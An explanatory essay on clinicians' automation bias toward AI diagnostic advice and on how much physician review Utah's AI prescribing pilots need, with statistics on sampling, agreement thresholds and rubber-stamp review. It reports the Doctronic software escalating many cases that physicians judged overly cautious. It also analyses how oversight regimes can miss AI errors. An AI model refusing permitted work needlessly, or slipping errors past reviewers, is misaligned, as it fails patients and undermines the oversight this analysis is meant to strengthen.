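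Clinicians sometimes agree with an AI's wrong advice without having relied on it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians made the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 56.9% of cases when they could see its diagnosis, and in 40.4% when they couldn't. Those who saw it would probably have made most of the same mistakes anyway, and the difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

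Measures based on a first answer avoid this problem. Raees and Papangelis describe two, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer is wrong and the AI's is right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their first answer when it is right and the AI's is wrong. The table applies the same idea to four studies, although only the last three recorded a first answer.

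| Study | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and colleagues, mostly nurses | 84% | 50% | 34 points |
| Küper and colleagues, dermatologists | 10% | 14% | −4 points |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology physicians | 64% | 35% | 29 points |
| *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, ear doctors | At least 84% | At most 33% | At least 51 points |

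The ear doctors initially disagreed with the software in 499 of 1,300 image readings. They then adopted its diagnosis 395 times, and it was right in 379 of those. They rejected it 104 times and ended up with the right diagnosis in 33. In the other 71, the doctor was wrong, but the published counts don't show whether the software was wrong too, so the table can only give limits.

The dermatologists are the most worrying group, because they switched to right advice slightly less often than to wrong advice and showed no sign of being able to tell the two apart. They didn't necessarily prefer wrong advice, since the lesions they misjudged at first probably looked misleading, which would have made the right advice seem implausible.

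In the other three studies, trust followed accuracy only loosely. Participants in the study by Choudhury and colleagues were about three times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. By the earlier calculation on overrides, reviewing advice this well improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 75% of the time, even if reviewers replace every wrong answer they reject with a correct one.

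### A trial with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources.

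Half the physicians got the six recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of them. Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from then scored it on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
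| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The average understates the effect where it occurred. If the errors did not affect scores in the three cases without them, the reasoning score in the other three fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician adds that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors did not affect the scores of those who never consulted it, the drop in those three cases was nearer 40 points among those who did.

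However, the trial had no group without AI, so the 14-point difference combines two effects. The planted errors misled some physicians, and they also replaced correct advice that was helping the control group. A physician who spotted and ignored every error could still have scored below the control group for lack of that help. The 14 points are the difference between getting wrong advice and getting right advice, and the drop from what physicians would have scored alone may be much smaller.

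Zwaan and colleagues, who proposed the four-zone framework, reply that wrong information from a human colleague has the same effect. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies of health professionals, offers some support for this. In two of the studies, clinicians with a negative view of AI accepted advice more often when they believed it came from a person, so a colleague's mistake might mislead them even more than an AI's.

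The reply is a good reason not to treat credulity as peculiar to AI, but the errors can still do harm. A faulty model can affect more patients than a mistaken colleague, because it can give the same wrong advice in every hospital that uses it. Choudhury and colleagues also point out that a human colleague shares accountability and can clarify what they meant. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions, though its answers may support the original mistake.

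### A traffic light for each recommendation

The follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three LLMs from different families.

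The group with these signals scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. This is encouraging, since the physicians' earlier training had evidently left room for improvement. The trial tested both signals together, so it can't show how much each contributed. I suspect the traffic light contributed more, because a general accuracy figure doesn't show in which three cases the advice is wrong.

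The planted errors also made the test easier for the traffic light than real errors would, because the researchers inserted mistakes that the other models would not be expected to make. A real error is more likely to come from a hard or misleading case, where several LLMs may make the same mistake and the physician would see a green light. And if three models can detect a bad recommendation, the software could revise or withhold it before a physician sees it.

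### Advice that nobody asks for

Clinicians can also miss good advice by not asking for it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Clinical Reasoning*, 22 UK physicians answered structured questions on four written cases and had access to an LLM for two of them. They scored 66.3% without the LLM and 73.7% with it, but the LLM alone scored about 95%, 21.3 points higher than physicians who had access to it. The interaction logs showed that physicians directly asked it only 30% of the case questions.

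The LLM could have raised the physicians' scores by about 29 points (95 − 66.3), but it raised them by 7.4, roughly a quarter of the possible gain. That is close to the share of questions they put to the LLM. The match may be partly luck, since an answer to one question can help with another, but it suggests that the physicians lost more by not asking the LLM than by rejecting its answers.

The researchers recommend making the LLM a default part of the work instead of optional. This would probably reduce underuse, but it would also expose physicians to wrong advice on cases they would otherwise have worked out themselves.

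### Explanations

A 2023 experiment published in *JAMA* tested whether explanations help clinicians see when software has reasoned badly. It involved hospital clinicians in 13 US states and predates most current tools. Healthcare Dive reports that a standard model raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when images showed what the model had relied on. A systematically biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations reduced that loss by only 2.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

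According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models' explanations highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians mostly didn't use this evidence that something was wrong.

LLMs can explain their advice in words, which might work better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation itself was correct.

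| Output | Accuracy compared with no AI | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | +5.0 points | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | +2.5 points | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but their figures give little support for this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation, and followed right ones somewhat more often. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%). When the researchers analysed only cases where the model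 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant benefit. This restriction removes many of the cases where advice could matter, so the result doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless.

Radiologists in this experiment accepted wrong advice much more often when it offered several options, as the FDA's 2022 guidance expected of unregulated software. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five named options looks complete, so radiologists stop considering anything else.

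Citations are another kind of explanation. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians gave up correct answers more often when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one. They also switched to right answers more often when a source seemed to support those (77% of the time, against 34% without apparent support). Physicians who saw apparent support followed more advice of both kinds but were less selective. They followed right advice more often than wrong advice by 12 points, compared with 26 points without apparent support. The size of this difference is very uncertain because the wrong-answer figures rest on only 48 decisions and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random.

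Of the 13 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. Explanations about the particular patient did better than general accounts of how the model works. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that explanations change how much weight clinicians give to advice without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect.

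### Displayed uncertainty

Software could instead show how confident it is, so that clinicians check the doubtful cases more carefully. Research outside medicine suggests this may not help much. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers but didn't make them more accurate overall. In another experiment, showing the AI's confidence didn't improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI, and so often had no better answer when its confidence was low.

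Jackson and colleagues found only two medical studies of displaying an AI's certainty to users. In one, displaying certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but made them worse when the AI reported high certainty. In the other, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts. The results suggest that displaying certainty helps mainly when the certainty is low and the reader knows enough to act on it.

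The wording of a general warning may matter too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted samples by their proportions of dark and light cells, with help from an AI that gave wrong advice on one type of sample. On those samples, people made errors 29% of the time when told nothing about the AI's accuracy, 20% when told it was 80% correct, and 13% when given the equivalent statement that it was 20% wrong. The warning didn't seem to make people less accurate when the advice was right. But this was a simple visual task, and a warning that a doctor sees hundreds of times may soon lose its effect.

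### Training and answering first

Every physician in both of Qazi's trials had AI training, so training doesn't make doctors immune to wrong advice. Neither trial had an untrained group, so they can't show whether training helps. A review by Jackson and colleagues found little sign that it does. One study in the review found that teaching clinicians about AI didn't change their trust. Of the studies that looked at performance, one found that knowledge of AI made no difference and another found that it was associated with worse decisions.

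Part of the difficulty is that training can have opposite aims. The UK researchers want training to make doctors consult the LLM more, while Qazi's course taught doctors to evaluate its advice critically. A course that teaches only suspicion could lead doctors to reject more correct advice too. Feedback isn't an obvious solution either, because participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study still accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they were told after every case whether the recommendation had been right.

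Another proposal is to have clinicians commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can take the advice, among the few methods that improved appropriate reliance, though mostly in novices. But answering first may also make clinicians reluctant to give up a wrong answer. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment answered first, and they held on to their wrong answers at least as firmly as to their right ones.

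Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but hardly helped when they saw them afterwards. Everett and colleagues found no clear difference between showing the advice before and after. The ear doctors, who also answered first, accepted most of the correct advice, so committing to an answer doesn't always make clinicians unwilling to change it. Recording clinicians' first answers also lets a hospital measure how much they rely on the advice.

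### Experience, time pressure and blame

Wrong advice can mislead even experienced clinicians, though less easily than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

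| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience may do more to make clinicians sceptical of AI advice than to help them recognise which advice is wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors rejected 34% of the advice that contradicted them, compared with 16% for senior residents and 20% for junior residents. But the professors were right in only 42% of the cases where they rejected the advice, no better than the senior residents (47%). The junior residents were right in 8 of 48 (17%). The numbers are small, but the least experienced doctors may be the most likely to be wrong when they overrule good software.

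There is much less evidence on time pressure. The registration of Qazi's first trial, listed on Veeva, names fatigue and pressure to be efficient as likely causes of automation bias, but the trial varied neither. Choudhury and colleagues gave one group 45 seconds per case and the other no limit, but the groups also saw different cases, so the study can't isolate the effect of the time limit. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, says that people defer more when an output is hard to check. Rushed doctors can check less, so time pressure probably makes them more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong.

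Written cases might also exaggerate overreliance because no real patient is at risk. Raees and Papangelis note that people rely on AI less carelessly when the consequences of a mistake would be worse for them than the effort of checking. A doctor treating a real patient has more reason to check the advice, but less time to do it.

Fear of blame could push clinicians either away from the AI's advice, because malpractice law tends to protect ordinary care, or towards it, because a log of a dismissed warning looks bad in court. Both incentives depend on how a decision would look afterwards, so they could weaken the link between trust and accuracy. Their strength is unclear because no physician in these experiments risked a lawsuit.

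### What clinicians say and what they do

Surveys tend to find that clinicians are interested in AI but cautious about it. In *Physicians' Knowledge, Perceptions and Use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice*, a survey at one hospital in Oman, about 29.5% of participants said they used LLMs in clinical work, and only 15.8% rated ChatGPT "strongly helpful" for that work. Results from one hospital can't represent doctors elsewhere, and a cautious answer on a questionnaire doesn't show that a doctor will catch a wrong recommendation.

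In a study by Choudhury and colleagues, participants trusted wrong advice somewhat less than right advice, but their trust also depended on things unrelated to accuracy. For each extra point of agreement, on a five-point scale, that they wanted to use AI, their trust was 0.39 of a point higher. That makes a difference of about 1.6 points between the least and most enthusiastic participants, twice the effect of the advice being right. Participants who trusted one recommendation also tended to trust the next. Trust was lower on cases that seemed difficult, where participants might have needed the advice most.

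Clinicians' opinions of a tool can be just as poor a guide to its effects. The Nigerian health workers nearly always said that the LLM had helped, although their revised plans contained almost as many errors as the originals. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study rated all three kinds of output about equally helpful, including the list of five diagnoses, which led them to follow wrong advice at least twice as often as the other two did. A hospital choosing a format by these ratings would have had no reason to avoid the list.

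## How much clinician review is enough

Clinicians who review every case still miss some wrong recommendations, and the review takes time that the software is supposed to save. Utah's prescribing pilots are a useful example of how a regulator reduces review, because the state publishes its agreements with the companies and has released some results.

### What each form of review can stop

Suppose software renews metformin, a diabetes drug, for a patient whose kidney function has become much worse since the last prescription. The drug can now build up to dangerous levels in the body. Whether a clinician prevents the harm depends on whether and when they see the case.

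| Form of review | What it can stop | What it can only discover |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, before action | Any error the clinician recognises | Nothing further |
| Every case, afterwards | The rest of a course of treatment | Harm from the first doses |
| A sample, afterwards | The rest of the course for the few patients sampled | Faults that keep recurring |
| Only when the software asks | Errors in cases the software finds doubtful | Nothing, because nobody sees its confident mistakes |

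A physician who reviews the software's metformin renewal the next day can still cancel most of a 90-day supply, but the patient may already have taken the first tablets. Later review protects patients better when it happens daily rather than monthly and when the drug causes harm slowly. Reviewing only a sample mostly measures how often the software makes mistakes. That helps future patients if the company fixes the fault, but most patients already affected will never hear about it unless someone goes back through the records.

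Escalation, Utah's term for clinician review triggered by the software, happens before any action. In this case it works if the patient mentions kidney trouble or the program detects that a blood test is overdue. If the program detects no problem, no clinician looks at the case, so escalation also needs a check that doesn't depend on what the software detects.

Utah also lets patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, lets pharmacists tell which renewals came from the AI. This adds a check, because a pharmacist handles every prescription before the patient gets the drug. But Doctronic's own proposal, attached to the agreement, describes pharmacists as overburdened by refill requests.

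None of these checks helps much if the reviewer never sees the important fact. Utah considered whether renewals should require access to the patient's existing health record (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

### The Utah pilots

Three companies are piloting AI prescribing, and in each pilot physicians start by approving every prescription and move towards checking a sample. Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Legion Health renews psychiatric maintenance drugs such as antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. Nolla Health issues first prescriptions, but only for acne treatments applied to the skin.

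| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case before issue | 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs | 250 requests | 100 patients, with two physicians per case |
| Every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | About 500 patients |
| Sample | 5% to 10% a month | Monthly, at random | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95%, and no missed "hard stop" |

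A hard stop is a fact about the patient that means the software must hand the case to a person. Legion's hard stops include suicidal thoughts, signs of mania and pregnancy, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Nolla's include pregnancy, severe acne and being under 18.

Published accounts of the later stages are inconsistent. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says physicians will check 10% of cases in Doctronic's second phase, but the signed agreement requires them to check all cases. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician per case in Nolla's first stage and daily reviews in its second. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes two physicians per case and weekly reviews for the same stages. Whether reviews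 are daily or weekly matters when a patient reacts badly to a cream.

Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months into the pilot. Its agreement ran to October 2026, and the state has to approve any extension. KSL reports that Nolla began its one-year pilot in October 2026, with physicians approving every prescription for the first 100 patients. The state's summary of the Legion agreement lists the stages but not which one the company has reached.

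Two more pilots had not begun by 8 October 2026. August AI will renew non-controlled maintenance drugs for stable adults, and Expect Fitness will write exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Holland & Knight report that in these pilots too, clinicians will at first review the output before it is used.

### Doctronic's first five months

The state published Doctronic's early results in May 2026. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

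| Software's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First physician agreed | 655 |
| | First wanted more information, second would have renewed | 43 |
| | Neither would have renewed on this information | 22 |
| Escalate (280) | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

These figures are rates scaled up for illustration, since neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the actual number of cases. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The true rate of agreement on renewals could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 94% if there were 250 requests, or from 82% to 96% if there were 100.

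Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, although the state has started an independent review. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Their objections were requests for more information, such as a laboratory result to confirm that the drug was still safe. This fits the medical bodies' argument that a renewal can depend on facts the software doesn't have.

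The 91% is a better guide to renewals than the 99.2% agreement Doctronic advertises, because it was measured on renewals. According to the company's proposal, the higher figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video and phone visits that compared the AI's treatment plans with the clinicians'. Both of Doctronic's chief executives were among the researchers. Because the two tasks are different, the gap doesn't show that the software got worse.

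Doctronic also reports that at least one of two physicians supported 97% of the recommended renewals. This figure is less impressive than it looks because a second physician reviewed a case only if the first had disagreed with the AI, so the extra review could raise the score but never lower it. If second physicians had also checked the 655 renewals that the first physicians approved, they would probably have questioned a few. Neither 91% nor 97% would be enough to pass Legion's first stage.

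### What a run of cases without an error can show

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found some potential weaknesses, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

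That is reassuring about the software and the physician together, but it shows less about the software alone, because a physician could block a dangerous renewal before it caused an incident.

Even a perfect record over 250 cases leaves room for a worrying error rate. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With 250 cases, this chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 1.2%. A convenient shortcut, the rule of three, puts the highest plausible rate at about 3/*n*:

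| Cases without a serious error | Highest plausible rate | Errors that rate would mean in 20,000 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 600 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 240 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits, or even zero. But a regulator who wants evidence that fewer than one prescription in 1,000 is seriously wrong needs about 3,000 checked cases with no serious errors.

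The rule also assumes that the cases are alike and independent. Doctronic originally planned to move on after 250 patients in total, which would have meant one or two patients for each of its roughly 190 drugs. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs before that group can advance. Doctronic's list sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, so if the groups match those classes, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list can leave the first phase. This is a clear improvement, because 250 safe renewals of heartburn tablets provide almost no evidence about blood thinners. Counting patients instead of prescriptions would be better still, because Doctronic says many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, and one misunderstood medical history could affect all three.

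Nolla's rule about hard stops has a similar weakness. Suppose only five of its first 100 patients should trigger one. If the software catches all five, it passes, but it could still plausibly miss up to 45% of such patients in the long run. The hard stops follow fixed rules, so the software will probably apply them reliably to what patients tell it. But a woman who doesn't know she is pregnant will answer a question about pregnancy wrongly, and five cases are too few to show how often such errors happen.

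Legion's thresholds are stricter, but chance affects them too. Legion requires agreement above 98% in 250 requests, which allows up to four disagreements. A system whose true agreement rate is only 97% would pass about one time in eight. It would almost certainly fail the next stage, which allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 requests, because it would typically have 30. But physicians in that stage check prescriptions after the software has sent them, so patients would already be taking the drugs by the time the reviews exposed the problem.

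### What a sample misses

In the final stage, physicians see only a fraction of the prescriptions. If they check a share *f* of them, and *k* contain serious errors, the chance that the sample includes none of the errors is about

(1 − f)ᵏ

If five of 1,000 prescriptions contain serious errors, a random 10% sample has a 59% chance of missing all five (0.9⁵). At 5%, the bottom of Doctronic's range, the chance rises to 77%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, physicians would have to check about 45% of the prescriptions, which would give up much of the saving.

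This also assumes that reviewers recognise every error in the sample. If they notice only half of the errors in a 10% sample, they will catch about as many as they would by reviewing a 5% sample and missing none.

Sampling is more likely to pick up an error the longer it continues. If the same thing happens every month, the chance that the sample includes no errors after six months is only about 4%. By then, though, around 30 serious errors will have occurred, and the sample would typically have included three of them.

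It is also hard to know what to do after finding a serious error, because one in 100 sampled prescriptions is compatible with a true rate far below 0.1% or as high as 5%. Utah's rule for Nolla is sensibly cautious. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case in the pilot. But the rule works only if somebody notices the event and connects it to the prescription.

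### Agreement and correctness

All the thresholds measure agreement with a physician, and a physician can make the same mistake as the software. Suppose 20 of 1,000 renewals should not go ahead. The software approves all 1,000, and the reviewer stops six of the 20. Agreement is

994 / 1,000 = 99.4%

This passes Legion's stricter threshold, although 14 of the 20 wrong renewals went out.

Disagreement can also be the physician's fault. In Doctronic's results, the second physician usually thought the first had been wrong to ask for more information. If physicians often disagree with one another, even good software can't reach 99% agreement with them. This is why Nolla's use of two independent physicians helps. If the two agree with each other in 94% of cases, software that agrees with each of them in 95% is doing about as well as anyone could expect. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more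 than 96% of its recommendations so far, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how often the clinicians agree with one another.

Only the patients' health can show whether a renewal was right. Doctronic must tell the state about any bad outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who goes to hospital with a bleed may never tell the company. The new benchmarks for Doctronic's final phase are patient satisfaction and the time a renewal takes, and neither would reveal harm. Nolla's patients have weekly check-ins, and those who don't improve go to a clinician. This is a better way to find treatments that fail, though acne is unusually easy to check with a photograph.

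Michelle Mello, who studies health law and policy at Stanford, called the Doctronic pilot's safeguards meaningful in a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* says the commentary also noted the limited evidence from before the launch and called for independent evaluation and public reporting. Utah has since begun to provide both. Its FAQ says outside auditors will examine decision logs from the newer pilots and stress-test the software.

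### When the software changes

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, because physicians thought many escalations were too cautious. The state said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it.

The state is right to be patient. In the scaled-up results, 87 escalations were unnecessary but 193 were appropriate. A looser setting that approves the 87 would probably approve some of the 193 too. It would also make the system different from the one physicians had been checking, so the agreement rates would no longer apply. The company could check the new version with far less work than starting again by running both versions on the same past requests and having physicians examine every case that only the new one approves.

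Mello describes a related danger, "scope creep", in which a vendor can change an accepted tool considerably without facing the same scrutiny as at the start. Doctronic hopes to add new drugs to its list. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that he would like to treat patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. Utah's agreements cover only named tasks, so each of these steps needs the state's permission. Whether a step would also need another full review depends on what the state writes into the next agreement.

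### Workload and routine approval

Full review may take less physician time than it sounds. If a physician needs three minutes per renewal, reviewing 20,000 renewals a year takes 1,000 hours, or about half of a full-time job. Checking a 10% sample takes 100 hours, so the saving is modest for one company in one state. Full review may not add much delay either, since Doctronic advertised renewals in under 30 minutes while physicians were still approving every one. But a million renewals a year would require about 25 full-time physicians, so the case for reviewing only a sample gets stronger as the service grows.

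A company can also save money by having physicians review faster. At 20 seconds each, one physician could approve 180 renewals an hour. If one renewal in 200 is seriously wrong, the physician would see about one such case an hour and have little time to notice it, yet the records would look the same as those from careful review.

A physician's name on an AI-issued prescription does not prove that the physician reviewed it carefully. Doctronic's agreement protects physicians from state discipline if they rely on the AI and serve only as the named prescriber.

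In Doctronic's early results, reviewers questioned 9% of the recommended renewals, which suggests they were paying attention. The agreement thresholds could weaken this scrutiny over time, because the reviewers work for a company that can advance only if they agree with its software. If agreement rises from 91% to 99%, we can't tell from the rate alone whether the software has improved or the physicians have stopped objecting.

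One way to test whether physicians catch the software's mistakes is to slip cases with known errors into their queue, as researchers have done in experiments on automation bias. If physicians catch nine in ten of these, a high rate of agreement on the real cases is some evidence that the software's recommendations are sound, but if they catch only two in ten, the company is paying for reviews that miss most errors. Another option is to hide the software's recommendation for a random share of cases until the physician has decided. The Doctronic agreement includes neither check, though both would be cheap to add.

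### Whether reviewers keep their skill

Doctors who rarely make a decision themselves may get worse at judging someone else's. The best-known evidence comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to highlight growths in the bowel. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others, and the researchers examined how well doctors did on the days without it.

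| Colonoscopies | Patients | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer, so finding fewer is bad for patients. The detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell by 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the result.

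But the study compared two three-month periods, and other things may have changed between them. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors would find fewer adenomas even if their skill hadn't changed. The last row of the table also supports an explanation other than lost skill, because AI usually helps doctors find more adenomas, yet these doctors found fewer with AI than they had before it arrived. Either they got worse so quickly that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the patients and working conditions were different. Three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose much skill.

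In a commentary in the same journal, Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College London, still treated the result as a warning and urged doctors to guard against a quiet loss of basic skills. That seems fair. The study is a good reason to run a longer one that tracks individual doctors and their workload, but it doesn't establish that AI made the doctors worse.

It also provides little direct evidence about prescribing. Spotting a growth on a moving video depends on constant visual attention, whereas checking a prescription renewal depends more on knowing the drug and asking the right question. Nobody seems to have measured whether physicians who check AI renewals get worse at renewals. Many of them presumably also see patients, which should help them maintain their skills.

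Utah's plan depends on reviewers staying skilled and available. If something goes badly wrong in Nolla's final stage, physicians have to go from checking 10% of prescriptions to checking all of them. A company that has let most of its reviewers go could rush the reviews, just when the software is known to be faulty. The state could require companies to show in advance that they have enough staff to check every prescription, or to stop issuing prescriptions until they do.

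### Putting review where errors do most harm

A flat 10% sample checks heartburn tablets at the same rate as blood thinners. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 prescriptions are for blood thinners, and these contain four of the five serious errors. Physicians who check all 100 before issue could stop four errors. If they instead checked a random 100 after issue, they would see half an error on average, too late to stop it fully.

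This works only if the company knows which cases are dangerous. Some are obvious from the drug, but others aren't, so physicians would still need to review a random sample of the remaining 900 to find problems that nobody predicted. Utah already advances Doctronic's drug groups separately. It could also permanently require approval beforehand for the riskiest groups, however well the software does on the rest.
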